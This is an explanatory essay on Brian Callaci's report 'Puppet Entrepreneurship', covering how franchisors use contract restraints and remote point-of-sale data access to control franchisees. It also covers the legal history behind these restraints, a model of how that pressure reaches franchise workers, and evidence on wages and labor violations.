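# Brian Callaci's "Puppet Entrepreneurship": technology and control in franchising

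## What did the report ask, and how does franchising work?

*Puppet Entrepreneurship* is a report on technology and control in franchising by the economist Brian Callaci, published by the research institute Data & Society on 27 January 2021. In franchising, a company that owns a brand (the franchisor) licenses it to legally independent businesses (the franchisees). Callaci asked when franchisors monitor franchisees electronically from a distance. After studying 530 franchise contracts, he concluded that they do so most often where franchisees are inexperienced and where the contract already restricts them tightly. He argued that some franchisees are real entrepreneurs while others carry out prescribed tasks under close watch, and that lawmakers could use this difference to assign legal responsibility for workers, both in franchising and in the gig economy.

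Callaci worked as a researcher for unions, including UNITE HERE and Workers United, before earning a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2019, according to his Data & Society profile. After his time at Data & Society, he became chief economist of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank in Washington. In 2026 he published *Chains of Command*, a history of franchising.

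### One restaurant

Franchisees, rather than the company, operated about 95 percent of the 45,356 McDonald's restaurants open at the end of 2025, according to the company's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators. Under the usual arrangement, McDonald's owns the land and building or leases them long-term, and the franchisee pays for the equipment, signs, seating and décor. Contracts generally run for 20 years. The franchisee pays an initial fee, then rent and a royalty, both as a percentage of sales.

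US franchisors must give every prospective buyer a Franchise Disclosure Document, which sets out the costs and risks and has the standard contract attached. In its *Franchise Disclosure Document* from a 2017 court file, McDonald's estimated that opening a traditional restaurant required an investment of $1,031,350 to $2,182,050, including a $45,000 initial fee. Across franchising as a whole, royalties typically run from 4 to 11 percent of gross sales, Callaci found in *What Do Franchisees Do?* (2021), an academic article that draws on the same number of contracts as the report. At 5 percent, a restaurant with $2 million in sales owes $100,000, even if it makes no profit. The franchisee keeps what remains after the royalty, rent, wages and other bills.

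The franchisee also hires the staff, so a cook who wears the McDonald's uniform at a franchised restaurant works for the franchisee rather than for McDonald's. More than two million people work in McDonald's franchised restaurants, while the company itself employs a little over 150,000.

It is harder to say who decides how a franchised outlet runs. In Callaci's account of the industry's early decades, Burger King sought to set prices, suppliers, menus, recipes and opening hours, and even how employees made the fries and greeted customers. Disclosure documents still include similar warnings. Built Custom Burgers (2025), a small chain, tells would-be franchisees that they may have to buy from suppliers the franchisor picks, and that the contract may control what they sell, how they market it and when they open. McDonald's, by contrast, says its franchisees control all employment matters and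 their own marketing and pricing.

Part of the disagreement about prices is over what counts as control. In *The Balance of Power in Franchising*, Atz, Eliason and colleagues (2026) coded the disclosure documents of about 4,500 chains. They treat a franchisor as influencing prices if it determines the price of any retail transaction, for instance by making outlets honor every chain-wide discount. A franchisor could meet that definition even if its franchisees choose the everyday price of a burger.

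Franchisors had a commercial reason to work this way. White Castle, an older hamburger chain, owned its restaurants and employed the people in them, so it grew slowly. A franchisor expands with its franchisees' money, and the franchisees also work in the business. In a 2026 interview with the podcast Pitchfork Economics, Callaci grants this and agrees that an owner with money at stake will usually try harder than a salaried manager. He objects that the arrangement also protected the franchisor from the legal claims White Castle would face if its workers unionized or sued over unpaid wages.

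Franchising is a large sector, but estimates of its size differ. The International Franchise Association (IFA), the franchisors' trade body, counted 832,521 franchised outlets in the United States in 2025. Its *2026 Franchising Economic Outlook* forecast 845,000 outlets and nearly 8.9 million jobs for 2026. In *Nearly 300 Industries Offer Franchise Opportunities* (2021), the U.S. Census Bureau reported far fewer outlets for 2017 (498,234) but more workers (9.6 million), and sales of $1.7 trillion. That seems to be the latest federal count, since the Bureau's list of *2022 Economic Census Data Releases* includes no nationwide franchise table.

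The count with fewer outlets has more workers, which the eight years between the two counts cannot explain. Different definitions probably explain some of it. The census includes new-car dealers and soft-drink plants, which are big operations, and it averages about 19 workers per outlet, compared with 10 or 11 in the association's count. Fast food is the natural example on either count, since limited-service restaurants employed a third of the franchise workers in the census.

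### Restraints, employers and the fissured workplace

Three legal terms recur in Callaci's writing on franchising. One is *vertical restraint*, a contract term by which a firm at one level of production or distribution limits the business choices of a firm at another. An example is a clause that requires a restaurant to buy its ketchup from an approved supplier. Many industries use such clauses, but Callaci regards the use of a great many at once as the defining feature of franchising.

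*Misclassification* means treating someone as an independent business when the law would count them as an employee. In 1966 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US law on unions and collective bargaining, ruled that drivers who sold ice cream from a Mister Softee franchisee's trucks were employees, although their contracts called them independent contractors. The Board based its ruling on the control that the franchisor and franchisee exercised over the work.

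*Joint employment* is a legal finding that two firms are both responsible as employers of the same workers. Everyone agrees that the worker is an employee, and the dispute is over who else is responsible as the employer. In 1968 the same Board decided that Southland, the franchisor of the 7-Eleven stores, was not a joint employer of a franchisee's staff because it did not control the store's labor relations. Southland could shape the work through the contract, as long as it left hiring, firing and shift schedules to the franchisee. The tests for joint employment have changed several times since.

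Franchising is part of a wider pattern that the economist David Weil named the *fissured workplace* in a 2014 book. A lead firm gives work that its own employees would once have done to an outside business, such as a subcontractor, a temporary help agency or a franchisee. The work may hardly change, but the workers are not employed by the firm that earns most of the money, so they are not covered by its pay scales, promotion ladder or union agreements. Callaci contrasts this with General Motors in the mid-twentieth century, where janitors and assembly workers were employed by the same company and could both claim a share of its profits through the United Auto Workers.

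Weil's idea leaves open how a company can control work it sends outside. A company would normally expect to lose that control, but a restaurant chain needs it because customers come for the same experience at every location. Callaci argues that chains keep control through vertical restraints, and that without them a company like McDonald's would have to own its restaurants and employ the workers to control them to the same degree.

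### How control by contract became lawful

In the early 1960s it was far from clear that a franchisor could legally impose such terms. Callaci's *Control without responsibility* (2018), a working paper that became an article in *Enterprise & Society* (2020), covers this history from 1960 to 1980. Antitrust law let a company control its own branches freely but put much tighter limits on its control of other companies. Many of the officials who enforced the law thought it was meant partly to protect small firms from domination by large ones.

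Franchisors wanted a great deal of control. Ray Kroc, who built McDonald's into a national chain, said of franchisees, "You can't give them an inch." One Mexican food chain's operations manual began with instructions to put the key in the door, open it and turn on the light. In 1965, the president of the International Franchise Association (IFA) asked a Senate subcommittee to let franchisors use contracts to impose the same controls that a company could order at outlets it owned. The subcommittee's chief counsel wondered what independence the franchisee would have left.

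Franchisors won their first victory at the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that helps small firms borrow, rather than in antitrust law. The agency had turned franchisees away because it considered anyone who must follow a franchisor's manual to be part of the franchisor's business. It reconsidered this policy at a hearing in 1966. Its general counsel, Philip Zeidman, admitted in a memo that most participants were franchisors or associations representing them, but he still recommended that the agency ignore control and ask only whether the franchisee had a right to the profits and bore the risk of loss. The agency agreed. Zeidman was later the IFA's Washington counsel, from 1970 to 2016. By 2014, about 43 percent of first-time franchisees were financing their purchase with the agency's loans.

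The courts were less helpful to franchisors. In *White Motor* (1963), the Supreme Court said it knew too little to set a general rule on restraints other than price-fixing. Four years later, in *Schwinn*, it struck down contracts that barred a bicycle maker's franchisees from selling outside their territories, and held such terms illegal whatever the justification. Schwinn's dealers bought the bicycles and resold them, whereas a chain like Burger King mainly licenses a name and a method. The ruling might therefore not have applied to such a chain, but franchisors worried for ten years that it would.

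In 1970, a federal court ruled that the Chicken Delight chain could not force franchisees to buy supplies from it as a condition of using its name. In response, franchisors largely stopped requiring such purchases. Instead, they drew up lists of approved suppliers and took their income as a royalty on sales, terms that are now part of the modern franchise contract.

The law changed in 1977 with *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania*. Sylvania, a television maker, had limited where its franchised dealers could sell, much as Schwinn had. This time the Supreme Court accepted that such limits might be good for competition. It overruled *Schwinn* and told judges to weigh the benefits and harms of each non-price restraint case by case. The Court extended the same treatment to maximum resale prices in 1997 and, in *Leegin* (2007), to minimum resale prices, which had been banned outright for 96 years.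 Callaci describes franchisors after *Leegin* as free to control even what their franchisees charge. That is slightly too strong, because a court can still find a particular price restraint unlawful, though the burden of proof now falls on whoever objects.

Franchisors wanted antitrust judges to let them run a chain as one organization, but they wanted everyone else to treat it as hundreds of separate businesses. At a 1971 IFA meeting, one of the association's lawyers scolded McDonald's for accepting a legal standard taken from employment in a lawsuit over a non-compete clause, because restaurant workers might then win the right to bargain with McDonald's itself. In 1972 Robert Pitofsky, then a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, told the industry that antitrust law should protect franchisees' independence if they were independent businesses, and that the principles of labor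 law should apply if they were closer to employees. Franchisors avoided most of the constraints of both antitrust and labor law. When federal regulation came in 1978, it was a disclosure rule, the approach the IFA had lobbied for. It requires franchisors to tell buyers what they are signing but doesn't change the balance of power in the contract.

Callaci relies heavily on transcripts of IFA meetings, along with congressional hearings and government archives. These are very good evidence of what franchisors wanted, and they come close to showing that franchisors brought about the loan rule. The evidence that franchisors influenced the Supreme Court's decision in *Sylvania* is weaker. The opinion resembles the IFA's brief, and only two other groups, both representing franchisors, filed briefs of that kind. But in the same years economists were replacing lawyers in the top staff jobs at the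 antitrust agencies, and scholars associated with the University of Chicago were persuading judges that antitrust law should focus almost entirely on consumer prices. The Court might well have ruled the same way without the IFA.

People in the industry reject the more basic idea that brand standards amount to control over employment. MSA Worldwide, a franchise consultancy with an interest in the question, calls Callaci's book "advocacy with footnotes" and maintains that federal law requires brand standards. It has a point about trademarks, since an owner who licenses a name without controlling quality can lose the rights to it. That explains rules about how to cook chicken, but it does less to explain bans on running a competing business after the contract ends. Atz and colleagues found that such bans, along with restrictions on pricing, suppliers and products, became nearly universal between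 2009 and 2024.

A franchisor today can lawfully put almost any instruction into the contract, such as a requirement to use the approved supplier, offer the chain's discounts or close at midnight. Checking that the franchisee complies is difficult because head office is far from the restaurant, and an inspector or secret shopper sees only one visit at a time. A remote connection to the franchisee's computers can show the sales at any hour. "Puppet Entrepreneurship" asks what that connection adds to the control a franchisor already has by contract, and why a franchisor would want it with some franchisees more than with others.

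## What did 530 contracts show about electronic monitoring?

By 2017, most large US franchisors had the right to access their franchisees' computers and data remotely, without asking each time. In his 2021 article, *What Do Franchisees Do?*, Callaci found this right, which he calls independent data access, in 79 percent of 530 franchise contracts.

Independent access lets a franchisor read an outlet's records directly instead of relying on sales reports from the franchisee, who can leave things out. Franchisors usually get this access through the point-of-sale system, the software connected to the cash registers, which records each sale as it happens. A franchisor can use those records to see what an outlet sold, at what price and at what time, and so whether it was open when the contract said it should be. McDonald's has also connected its franchisees' payroll systems to its own.

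### How Callaci built the data set

The contracts came from Franchise Disclosure Documents. The Federal Trade Commission doesn't collect these, but several states do, including Wisconsin. Callaci obtained all 1,029 documents that franchisors filed there in 2017. The contracts are national despite coming from one state, because a franchisor files the same standard contract everywhere and attaches any changes a state's law requires.

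He then excluded every chain with fewer than 80 outlets nationwide, to avoid what he calls "fly-by-night" and marginal operators. That removed 499 documents, nearly half of the total. The results therefore cover only established chains, and small or new franchisors may monitor their franchisees differently. Each chain counts once, whether it has 80 outlets or more than 27,000, so 79 percent is a share of chains, not of franchisees.

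Callaci used the same contracts in earlier work, where some details differ. *Franchising as Power-Biased Organizational Change* (2018) put the cutoff at 85 outlets. *Why Do Firms Impose Vertical Restraints?* (2019) put it at 80 but dated the filings to 2016, with data from 2015. These differences hardly affect the findings.

A mix-up over fast food is more likely to mislead someone who looks up the numbers. In the text of the 2018 paper and of Callaci's doctoral dissertation, *The Historical and Legal Creation of a Fissured Workplace* (2019), the share of fast-food contracts giving the franchisor data access is given as 90 percent. The tables in both works list it as 83 percent, as does the 2021 article. The 90 percent figure is for the franchisor's right to withdraw money directly from the franchisee's bank account.

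### Access by industry

The table shows how common independent data access was in each industry with at least 15 contracts, according to Callaci's article. At limited-service restaurants, which are mostly fast food, customers order and pay before they eat.

| Industry | Contracts | Share with independent data access |
|---|---|---|
| Snack and drink outlets | 40 | 93% |
| Full-service restaurants | 29 | 93% |
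| Retail | 57 | 88% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 29 | 86% |
| Limited-service restaurants | 78 | 83% |
| Other services | 44 | 80% |
| Professional and technical services | 30 | 77% |
| Construction | 34 | 76% |
| Hotels and motels | 39 | 74% |
| Health care and social assistance | 29 | 72% |
| Administrative and waste services | 55 | 71% |
| Education | 17 | 71% |
| Real estate and rental | 26 | 62% |
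| All industries | 530 | 79% |

Even in real estate and rental, the lowest row, most contracts include the right. But the contracts don't show whether franchisors use it. A franchisor that checks sales every hour looks the same in these data as one that logs in once a year to check that the royalty is correct. The documents also show only the terms offered to new buyers, so a franchisee ten years into a 20-year contract may have signed different terms.

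### Inexperienced franchisees and restrictive contracts

*Puppet Entrepreneurship* links remote monitoring to inexperienced franchisees and to heavy use of vertical restraints, according to Data & Society's summary of Callaci's findings. The link with restraints makes sense if franchisors use monitoring to check that franchisees follow them. Monitoring could instead have replaced restraints, since a franchisor that can see everything might need fewer rules and could judge franchisees by their results. In that case, the contracts with the most monitoring would have had the fewest restraints.

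The industry averages in the 2021 article fit this result loosely. In real estate and rental, franchisees must buy an average of 14 percent of their supplies from sources the franchisor restricts, and 62 percent of contracts include data access. In retail, the figures are 63 percent and 88 percent. Restaurants fit less well, because limited-service chains restrict supplies and hours more than full-service chains do, yet a smaller share of them have data access. The data include only 29 full-service chains, though, so that gap amounts to about three contracts.

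Inexperience is harder to measure, because a standard contract is the same for a first-time owner and for a company that already runs forty outlets. "Inexperienced" can therefore only describe the kind of franchisee a chain tends to recruit. One explanation for the pattern is that novices know little about the business, so the franchisor loses little by telling them how to do the work and checking that they do it. A kinder explanation is that novices need help, and head office can spot trouble in the sales figures early enough to offer it. It is hard to tell from the contracts which explanation is right, because a data-access clause would look much the same under either.

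In the 2019 working paper, Callaci found that chains with longer training programs made more use of all six restraints he studied. Like earlier researchers, he treated longer training as a sign of a valuable brand. But a chain might also train people for longer because they know less when they arrive, in which case the result would fit the finding about inexperience.

These are correlations from one year of contracts, so they can't establish that franchisors monitor franchisees because the franchisees are novices or because there are many rules to enforce. Industry differences could explain both patterns. Restaurants, for example, use electronic cash registers and need a uniform menu, and they may also attract first-time owners.

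### Two types of franchising

Callaci used these patterns to propose two types of franchising. In *entrepreneurial* franchising, the franchisor treats the franchisee as an independent and knowledgeable businessperson. In *effort-intensive* franchising, Callaci writes, franchisees "execute prescribed tasks under close monitoring by the franchisor." A real estate broker who pays for a national name but decides how to find and serve clients would be close to the first type. A sandwich shop owner who follows the manual, buys from the approved list and reports every sale to head office would be close to the second.

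He had already outlined the distinction in the 2019 working paper, but did not connect it to electronic monitoring. He suggested that chains that place few restraints on franchisees rely on their skill and judgment, while chains that control most details seem to want someone to supervise the workers.

The typology has to combine data access with many restraints and inexperienced franchisees in the same chain. Data access alone can't sort chains into these types because nearly four in five contracts include it, and almost any franchisor needs accurate sales figures to collect the right royalty, even from a franchisee it otherwise leaves alone.

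In the working paper, Callaci measured the correlations among six restraints, which did not include data access. Nearly all were positive, but he described them as quite weak. The strongest, between site approval and mandatory opening hours, was 0.29, where 1 would mean that the two always occur together. He decided against combining the restraints into a single index of control because different restraints may serve different purposes.

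The correlations are weak partly because about 91 percent of the contracts restrict which products the franchisee can sell, and a term that nearly every chain uses can't vary much with anything else. Even so, the correlations should be stronger if franchisors fell neatly into two types. It seems safer to treat the two types as ends of a range, with many chains in between.

### Do franchisors want local knowledge or effort?

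The two types correspond to two economic explanations of why a company would franchise at all.

One explanation is local knowledge. Francine Lafontaine and Sugato Bhattacharya argued in 1995 that franchise contracts give authority to risk-taking local owners who know their own markets better than head office does. Canice Prendergast made a more general argument in 2002 about anyone who hires someone to act for them. When conditions are uncertain, the person in charge doesn't know which tasks are worth doing, so it is better to delegate decisions and pay for results. In stable conditions, they know what needs doing and can prescribe it, check that it happens and pay a salary.

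The other explanation concerns the franchisee's effort, which the franchisor can't observe directly, and their interests differ somewhat. A share of the profit gives the franchisee a reason to work hard, but the brand weakens that reason. Because the brand draws customers, a careless owner can benefit from the reputation that other outlets have built, while a bad meal at one outlet hurts the whole chain. The franchisor therefore has a reason to monitor even an owner who keeps the profits, and to terminate the contract of one who slacks.

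Callaci argues in the 2021 article that restrictive contracts fit the effort explanation much better than the local judgment one. A franchisor that wanted franchisees' local judgment would leave the important decisions to them, but these contracts prescribe most decisions and add remote monitoring.

This is persuasive about the most restrictive contracts, but the 2019 working paper complicates it. In that paper, Callaci tested which characteristics of a chain predict its use of restraints, and the results fit Prendergast's theory fairly well. He measured risk by the share of a chain's outlets that had closed or changed hands in the previous three years. Riskier chains were less likely to set opening hours or control prices, as the theory predicts. Chains spread across more states also made less use of four of the six restraints. Callaci suggested that when head office knows less about local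 conditions, a chain may benefit from letting franchisees decide.

The same test gave less support to the effort explanation, which holds that franchisors impose restraints to stop franchisees from coasting on the brand. If that were so, franchisors with the most valuable brands should impose the most restraints, since they have the most to lose. Callaci's measures of brand value gave conflicting results. Chains with longer training had more restraints, but older brands were less likely to restrict products or prices. He found no clear evidence for the theory, though he suspected that brand age partly reflected something else, such as a chain's stage of growth. All the characteristics together explained only about 9 to 21 percent of the variation in each restraint.

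I think the two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they look.

Prendergast's theory helps explain why chains in stable, predictable businesses prescribe the work, but it has more trouble explaining how they pay. In his model, people who get close instructions earn a salary, while those paid by results are free to choose how they work. A tightly restricted franchisee gets close instructions but still lives off the profits. The effort explanation can account for this combination, because the franchisor knows what it wants done and uses both the profits and the monitoring to get the franchisee to work hard at it. However, none of the 2019 tests included data access, so they don't show directly which theory better predicts monitoring.

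### What newer contracts show

In a later paper, *Vertical Restraints and Labor Markets in Franchised Industries*, Callaci, Pinto and colleagues (2023) studied the labor market for franchise workers. They combined online job advertisements with 530 disclosure documents, apparently the same set.

In their 2026 study of newer contracts from about 4,500 chains, Atz and colleagues found that about 90 percent of chains now require franchisees to share point-of-sale data, up from 70 percent in 2009. Franchisors often enforce this by making franchisees use a particular data system that the franchisor licenses. The study almost certainly covers many small chains that Callaci's cutoff excluded, although some states exempt small chains from filing.

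The 90 percent is not directly comparable with Callaci's 79 percent. Atz and colleagues started from his list of restraints, but they used automated rules to code nearly 46,000 documents, and they counted required data sharing rather than independent access specifically. When a research assistant coded 39 documents by hand, the two methods agreed 84 percent of the time, and the team then revised its rules. The rise over time is probably real. The overall tightening of contracts was at least as strong among 170 chains the team could follow for the whole period, so it didn't come only from new chains with stricter contracts.

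This makes the typology harder to apply. If nine in ten chains require data sharing, the requirement is even less useful for identifying which type a chain belongs to, and several of the restraints are now nearly universal as well. Entrepreneurial franchising may be disappearing. But many franchisors may also reserve powers they seldom use, in which case franchisees are more independent than the contracts make them look.

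Atz and colleagues also point out that a franchisor watching sales in real time could see one outlet doing well and decide to open another nearby, a use of the data that has little to do with effort. The franchisee, meanwhile, can't see what the franchisor is planning. That matters more now that only about 20 percent of chains grant an exclusive territory, compared with a majority in 2009.

Some evidence suggests that contracts and practice differ. Atz and colleagues surveyed franchisees and received 350 responses, a response rate of roughly 1 percent or less. Many respondents didn't know about restrictions in their own chain's documents. They may have misunderstood the contract or signed an older, looser one, or the franchisor may not enforce the terms. The survey covered prices, suppliers and territories but not data access, so it's unclear how often franchisors look at the data they have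 a right to see.

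## How can monitoring a franchisee control the workers?

A franchisor can watch a franchisee through a remote connection to the cash registers, and the franchisee watches the workers. In his 2021 article, the companion to *Puppet Entrepreneurship*, Callaci built an economic model of how pressure on the franchisee could reach the workers. In the model, the franchisor tries to get effort out of the franchisee, who tries to get effort out of the workers. Neither can observe effort perfectly, so both rely partly on the threat of ending the relationship.

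Callaci adapted the model from older work on why employers pay more than they have to. A worker who could easily earn the same elsewhere has little to fear from dismissal, so an employer who wants the threat of dismissal to work must pay extra. Economists call this extra pay an *enforcement rent*. A franchisee's enforcement rent is the difference between what the franchise is worth and their *outside option*, which is what they could expect to have if they lost the franchise. Richard Riggs, a Dunkin' Donuts franchisee, told Congress in 1976 that his alternative to a restrictive contract was to open Riggs Donut Shop on the corner and compete with the chain. McDonald's seems to pay such a rent. Callaci cites a 1994 study in which Patrick Kaufmann and Francine Lafontaine calculated that the company leaves its franchisees money it could have taken in fees.

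### The franchisor and the franchisee

Callaci describes the franchisee's position with one equation:

U = (1 − t(e))v(e) + t(e)h

Here e is the franchisee's effort, and t(e) is the chance that the franchisor terminates the contract because that effort is too low. v(e) is the value of the franchise minus the burden of the effort on the franchisee, and h is the franchisee's outside option. U is the franchisee's expected payoff, allowing for the chance of losing the franchise.

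More effort always lowers t. It raises v at first, because profits grow, but at some point the franchisee's exhaustion from another hour at the restaurant outweighs the extra profit.

The franchisee chooses the effort that makes U as large as possible. At that point a little more effort neither raises nor lowers U, so its rate of change is zero:

(1 − t)v′ − t′v + t′h = 0

The prime marks mean "rate of change as effort rises". Rearranging gives:

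v′ = t′(v − h)/(1 − t)

Since effort reduces the chance of termination, t′ is negative. The gap v − h is positive as long as the franchise is worth more than the alternative. So v′ must be negative, which means the franchisee works past the point where the franchise is worth most to them. They accept the extra strain because it makes them less likely to lose the business.

The published article has h − v where this derivation has v − h, which reverses the sign, and Callaci's 2018 working paper has the same error. Both versions also assume that v always rises with effort. If it did, more effort would always leave the franchisee better off, and no level of effort would be best. The correction suits Callaci's argument that these contracts get more effort out of franchisees than a share of the profits alone would.

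Access to sales records makes t respond more sharply to effort. An occasional visit may miss a careless owner or catch a diligent one on a bad day, and the records let the franchisor tell the two apart more reliably. They could also help a franchisor justify ending a contract. Only about 2 percent of the contracts allow termination without cause, according to the later paper by Callaci and colleagues, so the franchisor usually needs to cite something the franchisee did wrong.

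An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose v = 100 + 20e − 2e² and h = 50.

| Monitoring | Chance of termination, t | Effort chosen | Value of franchise, v | t at that effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of termination | 0 | 5.0 | 150 | 0% |
| Loose | 0.5 − 0.04e | 6.3 | 147 | 25% |
| Tight | 0.7 − 0.08e | 7.1 | 141 | 13% |

A franchisee who puts in an effort of 5 faces a 30 percent chance of termination under either loose or tight monitoring. Under tight monitoring, working harder reduces that chance by more, and this difference alone raises effort from 6.3 to 7.1.

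Tight monitoring leaves this franchisee better off overall. The work is harder, but the risk of losing the business is lower, and U rises from about 123 to 129. With other numbers, U could fall. Reducing the outside option, however, can only hurt the franchisee. If h drops from 50 to 30 under loose monitoring, effort rises from 6.3 to 6.5 and U falls to about 118.

Callaci argues that franchise contracts do both. Besides data access, they contain many terms that make leaving more costly:

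- Non-compete clauses keep former franchisees out of the same business for an average of 19 months.
- In 93 percent of contracts, the franchisee must back the business with personal assets, and in 38 percent a spouse must do so too.
- A right of first refusal, in 85 percent, lets the franchisor step in when the franchisee tries to sell, which can put off other buyers.
- In 91 percent, the franchisor chooses where any lawsuit takes place, so a franchisee may have to litigate far from home.

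### The franchisee and the workers

So far the model explains why a franchisee works hard, but not what they work hard at. Callaci answers that other contract terms settle most of the decisions an owner would normally make, leaving the franchisee to make decisions about staff.

Franchisors' control over franchisees is clearest in limited-service restaurants, where contracts restrict, on average, where franchisees can buy 78 percent of their supplies. Ninety-five percent of the contracts limit the menu to approved products, 92 percent set opening hours, and 56 percent let the franchisor set maximum or minimum prices. More than three-quarters also let the franchisor change the operations manual on its own.

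If the price of beef goes up, an independent restaurant could find a cheaper supplier, charge more for a burger, drop it from the menu or close on slow evenings. A tightly restricted franchisee may not be able to do any of these things, but can still put fewer people on a shift, pay them less or get them to work faster. Callaci quotes earlier research in which people in the fast-food industry described schedules and weekly hours as among the main ways managers hold down costs. He also cites a McDonald's franchisee who complained that price caps were hurting her profits. She said the company told her to "just pay your employees less," according to a 2014 report in the *Washington Post*.

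The workers' choice of effort follows the same equation as the franchisee's, except that workers are not *residual claimants*. The franchisee keeps what is left after the bills and fees, while a cook earns the same hourly wage however fast the line moves, so the cook's main reason to work harder is to keep the job. If the franchisee supervises more closely, slacking becomes riskier, and the franchisee can get the same effort with a smaller enforcement rent, which means a lower wage.

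In 69 percent of limited-service contracts, franchisees also agreed not to hire workers away from each other, which directly reduced the workers' outside options. After state attorneys general investigated these no-poaching clauses, several chains announced in 2018 that they would end them.

Callaci took the link between monitoring and wages from Peter Skott and Frederick Guy, who described *power-biased technological change* in 2007. With a GPS device in a truck, an employer can see where the driver is and no longer needs to pay as much to discourage slacking. Skott and Guy showed that such a device can raise profits even if it is technically less efficient than what it replaces, because the employer gains from the workers' loss of power. Callaci argues that a franchise contract can have the same effect without any new device, by turning franchisees into "human surveillance cameras."

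This second level of the model has two weak points. First, an owner who was free to set prices and choose suppliers would also want to keep labor costs down. Restraints could still make a difference, because they rule out strategies such as charging more for better service from better-paid staff, and they leave the owner with little to work on besides labor costs. Second, prices, suppliers and opening hours don't appear in Callaci's equations for the franchisee and the workers, so he argues for the link between restraints and labor costs in words without establishing it mathematically.

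In Callaci's model, the franchisor takes a share of profits, so it benefits directly when wages fall. But a royalty on sales doesn't rise when wages fall, and it may shrink if service gets worse. Callaci acknowledges that he used profits for convenience, and says the franchisor and franchisee still divide the outlet's surplus. Callaci and colleagues also explain that a franchisor paid from sales tends to want lower prices than its franchisees do. Low wages help franchisees survive on those prices, which gives the franchisor some interest in keeping wages low, though less than the model implies.

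### Watching workers through the franchisee

Data access may also let a franchisor manage workers more directly. Karen Levy and Solon Barocas introduced the term *refractive surveillance* in 2018 for monitoring one group to learn about or manage another. For example, a store might use data it collects on customers to evaluate its staff. Callaci applies the idea to franchisors, which can learn about workers by monitoring franchisees.

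Callaci's main example is McDonald's. Its operations manual sets a maximum of 60 seconds for an order and three and a half minutes for the customer's "total experience". The company is also connected to franchisees' systems, so it can compare how busy a restaurant was with how much the franchisee spent on staff.

If a restaurant keeps missing the 60-second target, McDonald's can raise this with the franchisee as a service problem, without mentioning any worker. The franchisee then has to get the orders out faster, perhaps by pushing the crew or moving people from a quiet shift to a busy one. This lets McDonald's change how the crew works without instructing them directly. Callaci thinks franchisors have a legal reason to prefer this route, since directly supervising the workers could make the franchisors joint employers.

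Callaci draws here on the legal scholar Brishen Rogers. The example shows what the systems make possible, but not how often McDonald's makes such suggestions or whether franchisees feel they can ignore them. A visiting inspector with a stopwatch could also enforce a time target without a payroll connection, though less often.

### Is the extra effort efficient?

Many economists consider the same arrangements sensible. Oxford Economics' *The Value of Franchising* (2021), a study commissioned by the International Franchise Association, presents franchising as a way to reduce supervision, because an owner needs less of it than a salaried manager. On this view, the remaining monitoring protects the brand.

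According to Callaci, the economist Antony Dnes took this further in 1993 by arguing that even the terms that make leaving costly can be useful. Only someone who intends to work hard would sign such a contract, so the franchisor can infer from the signature that it has found the right person. The franchisee also keeps nearly all of what the extra effort earns.

Many franchisees do seem glad of the opportunity. In a survey of more than 4,000 of them, Oxford Economics found that 32 percent would not own a business if they weren't franchisees. The survey leaves out people who tried franchising and gave up.

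Callaci replies with a point from Alan Felstead's 1993 study of franchising. If an outlet sells more because its owner works harder, output has risen, but so has the effort used to produce it. Felstead is right that this differs from a gain in productivity, but it can still be worthwhile. In the invented example, tight monitoring raises the franchisee's effort from 5 to 7.1 and lowers the franchise's value to them by about 9. If the franchisor and the other outlets gain more than 9 from a better-run restaurant, the chain as a whole is better off. If they gain less, the contract only moves money to the franchisor at the franchisee's expense. The model can't show which case is more common.

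Callaci also doubts that signing a contract means a franchisee accepts everything that follows. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains. New owners spend money on signs, equipment and training that are worth little outside the chain, so over time they have more to lose and may work harder than they would have agreed to at the start. Some franchisees would also rather stop at a target income, while the franchisor earns more from every additional sale. Peter Singler, a lawyer for franchisees, told Congress in 1999 that new clients always said "Absolutely not" when asked whether they would sign again. But franchisees who consult a lawyer aren't typical.

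The defense is weaker for the workers. Dnes's argument depends on franchisees choosing the contract and keeping the profits. The cook didn't sign the franchise contract and gets no share of what faster work brings in. The cook did choose the job, but as Callaci points out, the case for aligned incentives covers only people who share the profits.

### What do wages and violations show?

If Callaci is right, workers should do worse where franchisees have strong incentives and tight restraints. Several studies are relevant, but most test only part of the mechanism.

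Krueger (1991), in *Ownership, Agency, and Wages*, compared company-owned and franchisee-owned fast-food restaurants in two data sets. The company-owned restaurants paid assistant and shift managers 9 percent more and full-time crew 2 percent more, and pay there rose faster with time in the job. Krueger's explanation, which was close to Callaci's, was that a salaried manager has less reason than an owner to supervise closely, so the company makes up for weaker supervision with better pay.

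For ordinary workers the difference is very small. Oxford Economics quotes Krueger's more exact figures of 1.7 percent for full-time crew and 0.5 percent for part-timers, which he called "trivial by most economic standards." At the 2016 average pay of $291 a week in limited-service restaurants, 1.7 percent is about $5 a week.

The comparison also provides little evidence about monitoring by the franchisor. A company-owned restaurant generally sells the same menu under the same rules as a franchised one, and head office can see its records without a contract clause. The gap therefore reflects the difference between an owner and a salaried manager. It supports the idea that owners supervise more closely, but not that restraints or data access make them do so.

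The gap in legal compliance looks much larger. Ji and Weil (2015), in *The Impact of Franchising on Labor Standards Compliance*, studied minimum wage and overtime violations at the 20 largest fast-food brands and found far more at franchised outlets than at comparable company-owned ones. In an earlier draft, *Does Ownership Structure Influence Regulatory Behavior?* (2009), they used federal investigation records and found that franchised outlets owed workers $4,265 more in back wages per investigation, roughly four times the average amount.

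Ji and Weil explain this gap differently from Callaci. They argue that franchisees take more risks with the law than the company does because they bear only part of any damage to the brand. Their draft also notes that franchisors didn't explicitly monitor or punish franchisees for breaking labor law. On this account, part of the problem is that franchisors monitor franchisees too little. Callaci would expect the same gap because franchisees are under pressure to save on labor. The study doesn't measure data access, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

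Oxford Economics objects that neither study compares franchisees with independent small businesses. It made that comparison using 2018 and 2019 payroll records from about 3,700 franchised firms and 137,000 others. The franchised firms paid 2.2 to 3.4 percent more, but the difference was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The data did not include workers' age, education or experience, and differences in these could explain a gap that small.

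This is useful evidence against the idea that franchisees are unusually bad employers. It answers Callaci less well, because he sees company ownership as the alternative to control by contract. A comparison with company-owned restaurants would test his claim better.

Only Callaci and colleagues tested data access directly. They compared the pay that chains offered for the same occupation in the same local labor market and quarter, using about 8.7 million job advertisements from 2007 and 2010 to 2021. Chains with data access advertised lower pay, as did chains that controlled prices, products or opening hours and chains with no-poaching clauses.

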